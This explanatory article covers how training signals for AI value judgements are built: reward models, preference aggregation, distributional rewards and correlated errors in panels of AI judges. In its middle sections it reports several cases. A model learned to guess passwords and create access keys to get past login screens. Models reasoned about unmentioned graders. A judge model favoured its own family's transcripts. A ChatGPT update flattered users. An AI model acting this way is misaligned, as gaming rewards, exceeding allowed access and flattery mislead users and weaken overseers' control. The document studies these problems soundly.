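# Several evaluators or one reward model: where the training signal for AI value judgements comes from

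## What does a reward model do, and what could take its place?

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining alone does not make a model helpful or decent, since the text includes abuse and prejudice. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, and its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a separate model called the reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and developers use its scores to train the language model, which researchers call the policy.

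A great deal hangs on the score. Suppose a grieving user asks whether his mother suffered at the end. One answer comforts him, another tells him the likely truth, and the policy will drift towards whichever the reward model scores higher. Some researchers have proposed that several evaluators, or several models that discuss the answer, should supply the score instead. ("Evaluator" here means anything that scores or ranks answers: a person, a reward model, or a language model with suitable instructions.)

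### From comparisons to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. People rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several people ranked the same answers, a rule merges their rankings. A reward model learns from the rankings to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The step from rankings to scores usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

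P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one, two or three points gives about 73%, 88% or 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer led by a point and 1.31 if it trailed by a point.

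The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a high score means only that an answer should beat the alternatives, not that it is acceptable. The formula also turns a 73 to 27 split in votes into a gap of about one point, whether each annotator wavered or two groups firmly disagreed. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point to the underlying assumption that human preferences reflect a single true reward function plus noise.

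### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many rounds, the policy starts to write answers unlike any that annotators compared, and the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

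r(answer) − β · log( p_new(answer) / p_start(answer) ),

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities of the answer under the policy and under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer twenty times more likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

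The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about seven times more likely relative to the others. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The exponential also magnifies scoring errors. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 150 times more likely relative to an equally good answer that it scores correctly. A reward model good enough for ranking finished answers may therefore be a poor target for training.

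Overoptimisation happens when the evaluator's score keeps rising during training while real quality falls. The drift penalty delays it but also limits what the policy can learn from correct scores.

A reward can favour behaviour the developer did not intend, even where the task looks concrete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release. A small share of the training tasks gave the model a login screen but no password. The reward favoured attempts that got past the screen anyway, by guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a test from other computer-use settings that had not shown this fault in training, and the model tried to guess login details in every run. The company removed the faulty tasks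 from later training runs. A person reading these transcripts could see at once that something was wrong, but it is much harder to spot the fault in a slightly too flattering answer to a moral question.

### Scores from language models

Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, so developers also use AI feedback. In constitutional AI, the version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. According to Conitzer and colleagues, this model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled A and B. Its probability of choosing A or B becomes a training example for the reward model, in place of a human vote.

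Training can also do without a reward model. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) used moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark to try both a small reward model that learned from AI-made comparisons and a language model that supplied the reward directly. A language model instructed to score or compare answers is called a judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and needs no explicit scorer. The policy still depends on whoever made the comparisons, so Coyne extends almost all of his analysis of RLHF to DPO.

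A judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. For the grieving user, the rubric might give four points for saying nothing false, three for acknowledging the loss and one for mentioning where to find support. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. A rubric makes the criteria open to inspection, but it also leaves a large part of the moral decision to whoever sets the weights.

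Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, is a popular way to turn such scores into training steps. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the evaluator scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Older algorithms needed an extra network to estimate how well the policy would normally do on a prompt, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

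On value questions, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can give a tiny difference more weight than a large one. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the best one gets a push of 1.41. If they score 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the best one gets 1.73, although the tenth of a point may be chance.

### Value judgements and checkable answers

For some tasks, the evaluator can be an exact check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation matches the known result. A value judgement, meaning a verdict on what is better, right or acceptable, has no agreed test of correctness. For example, a student might ask whether to leave university to look after a sick parent. Two answers may be equally well informed and differ only in how much weight they give to family duty against the student's own prospects, with no answer key to show which deserves the higher reward.

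*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, describes good values as care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than as a fixed set of correct values. An evaluator then has to recognise good judgement, which is difficult when nobody can check the evaluator's own judgement against an answer key. The usual recourse is an anchor, an outside source of verdicts such as human ratings, but people can dispute those ratings too.

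The meaning of disagreement among evaluators depends on why they are consulted. Coyne distinguishes three roles for human annotators: they may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators find a joke about a religion acceptable. If they are there to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can look at the joke and overrule all 100. If they supply evidence about what the community thinks, the finding is 60%, and labelling the joke simply "acceptable" discards that finding. If they have authority, the majority may decide, provided that majority vote is a fair way to settle such questions, and that claim itself needs a moral argument.

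Many prompts combine these. The student's question, for example, has medical and financial parts on which an answer can simply be wrong. Coyne recommends annotating each dimension separately, using a method that suits it, and this advice seems to apply to AI evaluators too.

### What supplies the signal now

Developers publish some information about where the training signal comes from, but little about the mechanism that produces it. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, that it uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude also uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations, answers in line with the stated values, and rankings of possible answers, all of which can be used to train later versions. So a good part of the value signal for new Claude models may come from older Claude models reading a text that Anthropic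 wrote.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that crowd workers still take part in preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also mentions reinforcement learning graders, which may be language models or fixed rules, and separate training environments for alignment and for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. At the end of training, the model's written output in around 5% of episodes in those environments included reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Anthropic thinks most such reasoning across training does not lead to gaming, but finds it more worrying in these environments than in coding tasks because it may undermine oversight. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. This is a concern in a model family that ranks its own answers, although the result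 comes from an evaluation and is not direct evidence about the graders used in training.

Neither the announcement nor the system card's summary of the training process discloses how many evaluators score an answer, or how their scores combine if there are several. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful difference in its training summary.

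In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it updates ChatGPT using reinforcement learning "with reward signals from a variety of sources". The phrase doesn't specify how many sources there are or whether more than one judges the same answer. OpenAI published this description after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings favour whatever pleases at the moment, so adding a source of reward can create a new way to score well as easily as it removes an old one. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among its improvements in alignment.

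The contrast between one reward model and many evaluators is therefore clearer in research papers than in commercial products. An outsider cannot tell from these descriptions whether one scorer or several shaped how a model talks about euthanasia.

### Four replacements and three purposes

The smallest change is to replace the single reward model with an ensemble of several, often trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The developer combines their scores, for example by taking the average or the minimum. A panel similarly uses several language models as judges, each scoring the same answer without seeing the others' scores.

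The members of an ensemble or panel usually share one target. A developer can instead choose evaluators that represent different values, such as the views of different social groups or different moral theories. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues built small reward models with separate training for commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and they report that the models consistently distinguished better answers from worse ones across these frameworks. A developer who uses such models must also decide how to weigh a deontological score against a utilitarian one. In deliberation, each model receives the others' verdicts or reasons and can revise its own before anything becomes a reward. Each arrangement needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several verdicts into one reward or one ranking, unless deliberation ends in unanimity.

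People want these arrangements for different reasons. Conitzer and colleagues give three for consulting many humans: a fairer system, more accurate feedback on questions of truth, and broader acceptance of the result. For training against AI evaluators, it helps to separate the aims of reducing noise in the scores, limiting the policy's ability to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and representing people's values more fairly. Conitzer and colleagues understandably don't list protection against exploitation, since exploitation arises when training optimises a policy against the verdicts for thousands of steps.

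Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee succeeding at another. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by half a point, and its scores also vary randomly from one reading to the next. Averaging twenty readings removes most of the random variation but leaves the half-point bias. The policy then gets a clearer signal that longer answers score higher, and may learn to pad its answers faster than before. Using several different judges would help only if they did not all overrate long answers. Averaging cannot remove a shared error, which is a mistake that every evaluator makes on the same answer.

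Taking the lowest score in an ensemble can make the ensemble harder to exploit, because an answer must score well with every member. If the evaluators represent different values, the same rule gives each of them a veto, and the policy will tend towards answers that nobody much objects to. That might suit a question about bomb-making, but on abortion it would be a substantive political choice, which a developer could make without noticing by choosing the formula because it looks robust.

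Representation can likewise succeed while the other two fail. A developer might weight five moral traditions exactly as a population does, but implement all five as different prompts to the same model. The weights would be fair, but an answer that exploited a blind spot in that model could still score highly with all five.

These problems also require different evidence. Scoring the same answers repeatedly reveals noise. Exploitation can be detected only after training, when quality has dropped on a measure that wasn't used in the reward. To assess representation, a researcher has to determine whose verdicts changed the outcome and by how much. Accuracy against majority labels can't be used for this, because those labels already reflect the majority's view.

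## What happens to disagreement about values in a single reward model?

A reward model gives each answer one score, however much the people who rated it disagree. Suppose a man asks whether to report a colleague who pads her expenses. Answer A tells him to report her, and answer B tells him to talk to her first. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B.

The Bradley-Terry formula fits this split exactly when A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Nothing has gone missing yet, since anyone who knows the two scores can work back to 60%. The change comes when developers train a policy against them. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the best policy under the drift penalty has

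odds of A over B = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β).

With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the policy gives A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A about 98% of the time. The same formula gives the policy's share of A for other splits:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
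| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the policy always gives the top-scoring answer. Researchers call this preference collapse, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it does the most harm to groups under-represented in the preference data.

Although raters are divided, the trained model gives A nearly every time, because training treats the vote share as a measure of how much better A is. This makes sense under the formula's assumption of one true reward plus noise, where A really is slightly better and the 40 raters made a mistake. But if the 40 really preferred the other answer, the model almost never gives it.

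The uniform model can still give more people the answer they prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the policy has no information about who is asking. If it gives A 60% of the time, only 52% of people get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving A 98% of the time raises this to almost 60%. But if the same 40% are in the minority across many questions, they get the answer they prefer only about one time in fifty.

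All this assumes, optimistically, that the reward model has learned the split correctly. Many datasets have one rater per comparison, or reduce several votes to a majority label, which makes 60 to 40 look the same as 95 to 5. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a popular open reward model on 150 pairs of answers, for which three annotators had estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 for prompts with several. The researchers then had a language model vote ten times on each training pair and required a wider score gap where the votes were lopsided, which raised the second correlation to 0.63. Three people's guesses are a weak measure of public opinion, but the reward model did worse on the prompts where people have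 more reason to disagree.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the outcome can differ from majority rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or reading of the instructions. They proved that with unlimited data, and with pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer in a comparison.

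Adding an answer that no rater ranks first can reverse the model's advice, even if no rater changes their mind. In the expenses question, a third answer, C, could tell the man to let the matter go. The 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 rank them B, C, A, because they would rather ignore padded expenses than report a colleague. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.60. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its count is (0.40 + 1.00)/2 = 0.70. B now gets the highest score, about 0.3 points above A. With β at 0.1, the policy gives B ("talk to her") about 95% of the time, whereas before C was added it nearly always gave A ("report her").

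A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the risk of passing over such a winner among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda. One could still defend B because nobody ranked it last, and theorists have long argued over which voting rule is fairest. But a developer who fits the usual formula adopts Borda without having chosen it. The result also depends on which answers were in the comparison set.

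Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport. If 21 of the 60 who favour A falsely say they prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.595 and A wins again.

A comparison also leaves out how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well-off and lose one point of value when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning it would give an average gain of 3.2 points, but users would vote four to one against it. With β at 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out would, after training, mention it about once in a million answers.

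A better algorithm cannot fix this using the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, show which answer has the higher average value. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when the hidden differences are independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, but disagreements about values rarely fit that description. They also acknowledge that taking the intensity of preferences into account would give the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

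### Whose ratings, and on what scale

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured how much such choices change a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs. Raters of the same answer differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with DPO, which doesn't use an explicit reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini score their outputs.

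Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Some of these differences carried over into the models trained on the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

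The handling of disagreement had a larger effect on toxicity than the sex of the raters. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, toxicity fell by:

| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's verdict | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

A five-point scale also did better than a yes-or-no scale (0.242 against 0.198). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The first conclusion seems well supported. Keeping every rating leaves more training data than majority voting, which could explain part of the gap between them, but averaging also reduces each answer to one label and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

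The second is less clear. Averaging also hides who disagreed, so the benefit may come from knowing how toxic people found an answer rather than from taking account of minority views. The study counts lower toxicity, as scored by one AI model, as success, although its own raters disagreed about what is toxic.

### Mistakes and different values

Whether to keep the 40 votes depends on why people cast them, which can't be determined from anonymous votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the same split can come from very different populations. A 60–40 split could come from 60 firm supporters of A and 40 firm supporters of B, from 100 people who each lean slightly towards A but waver, or from 20 people who prefer A and 80 who have no preference and toss a coin because the form requires a choice.

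Asking the same people again separates the first two cases. Two raters picked at random from a 60 to 40 split disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In the population of firm camps, people never contradict their own earlier answers, while in the wavering population they do so 48% of the time, as often as they contradict each other. The gap between the two rates measures the lasting disagreement. If people contradict themselves 20% of the time, the other 28 percentage points reflect stable differences between them. Identifying the coin-tossers requires a "no preference" option on the form. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. It also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so raters who remember their earlier choice will look firmer than they are.

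The same person can give the same reply very different ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at PRISM, a dataset of conversations with ratings out of 100. In 136 of 683 cases where one person rated two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 such conflicts over identical exchanges, the researchers attributed 25 to raters with no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. This breakdown covers only conflicting ratings, so it doesn't show that most ratings lack a real opinion behind them.

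In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may correct errors, but if lenient people are also less consistent, filtering for consistency also removes lenient views. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Consistency checks also don't detect when an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "supportive".

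Evaluators can also change their verdicts without making a mistake. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals. When experts scored proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The shares of scores that rose, fell and stayed the same are all exact eighths, which suggests that few scores were compared. Some experts may have reconsidered, as people do about moral questions, but in a repeat test such changes count as noise.

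The experts' own explanations didn't help much either. When Lin and colleagues edited a small language model to imitate each expert, adding the expert's stated criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The edited models matched the experts' scores exactly 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness, where scores depend more on outside knowledge and personal judgement.

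Another approach separates what a judge noticed from what the judge cared about. Two judges of the answers to the grieving user might agree that one is kinder and the other franker, and still prefer different answers. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call these two stages perception and prioritisation. They had 21 language-model judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked about each attribute separately, showing the answers in both orders, and used each judge's overall choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute.

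Two judges with a strong bias towards one position were excluded. Among the rest, judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, though all 19 found the same plan more specific. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 selected cases, with 93% agreement on attributes and 58% on the overall winner. The estimated attribute weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges. Even when two judges agreed on every comparable attribute, with at least 20 to compare, they picked different winners 14.5% of the time.

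Average agreement was high, but it was lower on questions of fact. Among judges who disagreed overall, agreement was 66% on whether the final answer was correct and 64% on factual accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the disagreement between AI judges may therefore come from factual errors. Agreement on harmfulness was 91.5%, but harmfulness is partly a value judgement, and models with similar training may agree about it without being right.

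Still, the separation helps a developer decide what to do next. If two judges disagree about whether an answer contains a falsehood, someone can check, but if they differ only in how much kindness should count, someone has to choose the weights. Cao and colleagues showed that such a choice can take effect without retraining the judge. Fitting new weights to human, AI or benchmark labels raised the judges' average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%.

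### What a rater's verdict is for

Even if we knew exactly why the 40 raters chose B, what to do with their votes would still depend on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence or exercising authority.

If the raters stand in for designers who prefer A, the 40 votes are noise even if they reflect deep conviction. A majority label may also be reasonable when raters supply evidence on a factual question, such as whether the company's rules require the man to report, because the majority of many fairly reliable votes tends to be right. But where the raters speak for the community or have authority over the outcome, as with the joke about a religion, the developer can't dismiss the split this way, and a fair settlement might give extra weight to a small group.

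The raters' role also determines whether agreement between them is a sign of good data. Developers often treat it as one. Coyne argues that this is appropriate when raters are extending a judgement or looking for a fact, but not when they represent a divided public. He contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, was aligned to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement.

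Either policy can be coherent, but Coyne thinks a company is inconsistent if it selects raters for agreement with its designers and also claims that they have authority as representatives of the public. The company could then appear to share responsibility for its model's values while keeping all the control. Coyne considers Constitutional AI a mixture too, because the written principles extend the designers' judgement, while the model that applies them draws on whatever its training text contains about the meaning of words like "harmful".

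### A distribution in place of a score

Where disagreement is worth keeping, the reward model needs some way to represent it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a spread of possible scores for each answer. In their dataset, half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness, with no label to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. This fell to 13.4% for a model that predicted a spread, when each answer was judged by the bottom 1% of its range. That model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement in safety came from judging answers by the bottom of their range, since the same model scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of prompts when answers were judged by their average score. The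 spread shows that an answer is contested, but not which views go together.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues instead propose a weighted set of reward functions, each with its own complete and consistent ranking. For a given prompt and pair of answers, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and q the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. The set is perfectly pairwise calibrated if q equals p for every pair, and ε-calibrated if the average of (q − p)² is at most ε. For the two original answers to the expenses question, functions with a combined weight of 0.6 should favour A and the rest should favour B. A single function that scores A higher has q = 1 and a squared error of 0.16.

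The method needs several votes on each pair but does not need to know who cast them. It first fits one reward function to the vote shares. If 60% of the votes favour A over B and this function fully favours A, it overshoots by 0.4. The next function is trained on this error, which pushes it towards B. The method then refits the weights on the two functions, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 remove the error for this pair. Over a whole dataset, each new function mainly fits the comparisons that the earlier ones fit worst.

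Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of raters, although finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. They also proved that removing the functions most at odds with the population worsens calibration by only a limited amount. They tested the method on four datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from other models. Sets of two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function that always picks a winner could reach. The gains tapered off at around six functions, and the functions ranked new answers in clearly different ways.

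That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 0.405 also predicts 60%, so its forecast for this pair is perfectly calibrated. The set adds several consistent viewpoints, each of which can be used to train a separate policy. A system could then show the man both answers, pick the policy that fits his stated outlook, or draw a policy at random by weight. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

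However, a learned function may combine opinions that few people, or none, hold together, because vote shares don't show how many raters hold both of two views. If 60% of raters favour reporting the colleague and 60% favour the strict answer to some other question, anywhere from 20% to 60% of raters could hold both views. Calibration also preserves bad votes along with good ones, so the annotator who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would count towards the vote shares like anyone else.

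## How many independent opinions does a panel of AI judges contain?

Pairwise calibration needs several votes on each pair of answers, and language models can supply them far more cheaply than people can. A developer could show the two answers about padded expenses to nine judges from different companies and reward the majority's choice. Nine votes are much better evidence than one if the judges make different mistakes, but no better if they all make the same mistakes.

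### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, above 50%, and that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these conditions, a larger odd-numbered panel is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Judges who discuss a case before voting lose some of the independence that the theorem requires.

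Take nine independent judges, each right 68% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, i) · 0.68^i · 0.32^(9−i), for i from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.87.

Three such judges would reach 76% and five would reach 81%. But when each judge is right less than half the time, taking a majority vote lowers accuracy. If nine judges are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 38% of the time.

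The first assumption is a problem for value judgements because there is no agreed set of correct answers. Researchers who measure panels usually treat the majority verdict of human raters as correct, and their results depend on that choice.

### The effective number of votes

The statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling supplies a way to measure what a lack of independence costs. Record a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and a mean pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

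(σ² / k) · (1 + (k − 1) · ρ).

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ).

For nine judges with a mean correlation of ρ = 0.391, the effective number of independent opinions is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

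| Mean correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges belonged to seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main tasks tested language inference, not values. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "a woman is carrying an umbrella" neither implies nor rules out that it is raining. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labelled by 100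 people, and counted the human majority as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers and were scored against fixed labels.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
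| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's lead over its best member on MNLI is within the noise, and on the other three datasets the panel scored lower than its best member. The last column comes from a simulation in which judges with the same error patterns voted independently. The simulated figure for MNLI is above Condorcet's 87% mainly because MNLI has three labels, so independent judges who erred would often split their votes between two wrong answers. The real panel fell 22 points short of the simulation on MNLI, 14 on SNLI and about 7 on each of the other two datasets.

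Kohli found that all nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that this label was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous labels would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where any judge dissented.

Some items may be hard for everyone, so models could make errors on the same items without being otherwise similar. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a language model.

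Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. The effective number of votes fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, and to 1.94 when Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing families did not by itself restore independence when all the judges worked from the same prompt.

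More sophisticated voting rules did little better. Kohli tested one rule that infers each judge's error pattern from the votes alone and another that weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any dataset. A third rule, which weights judges to minimise correlated error, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

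For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This overstates the independence of human labels, because they came from the same 100 annotators whose majority defined the correct answer. A mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

The choice of answer key also affects what counts as an AI error. All nine judges missed the human majority label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern. Three language-model judges each repeated at least 80 of 84 confident errors by another kind of AI judge, and where several people had rated the item, they were unanimous in only 10 of 72 cases. On a moral question, such an "error" could be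 a respectable minority view. But disagreement among people can't explain all of Kohli's result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Judges' votes are also correlated on the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges and found 3.36 effective votes on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. Ignoring this correlation makes results look more certain than they are. In samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted every vote separately gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

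### Why different models make the same mistakes

Before Kohli's study, Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared errors in over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Still, the overlap was greater between models from the same company and between models with the same architecture. It was also greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

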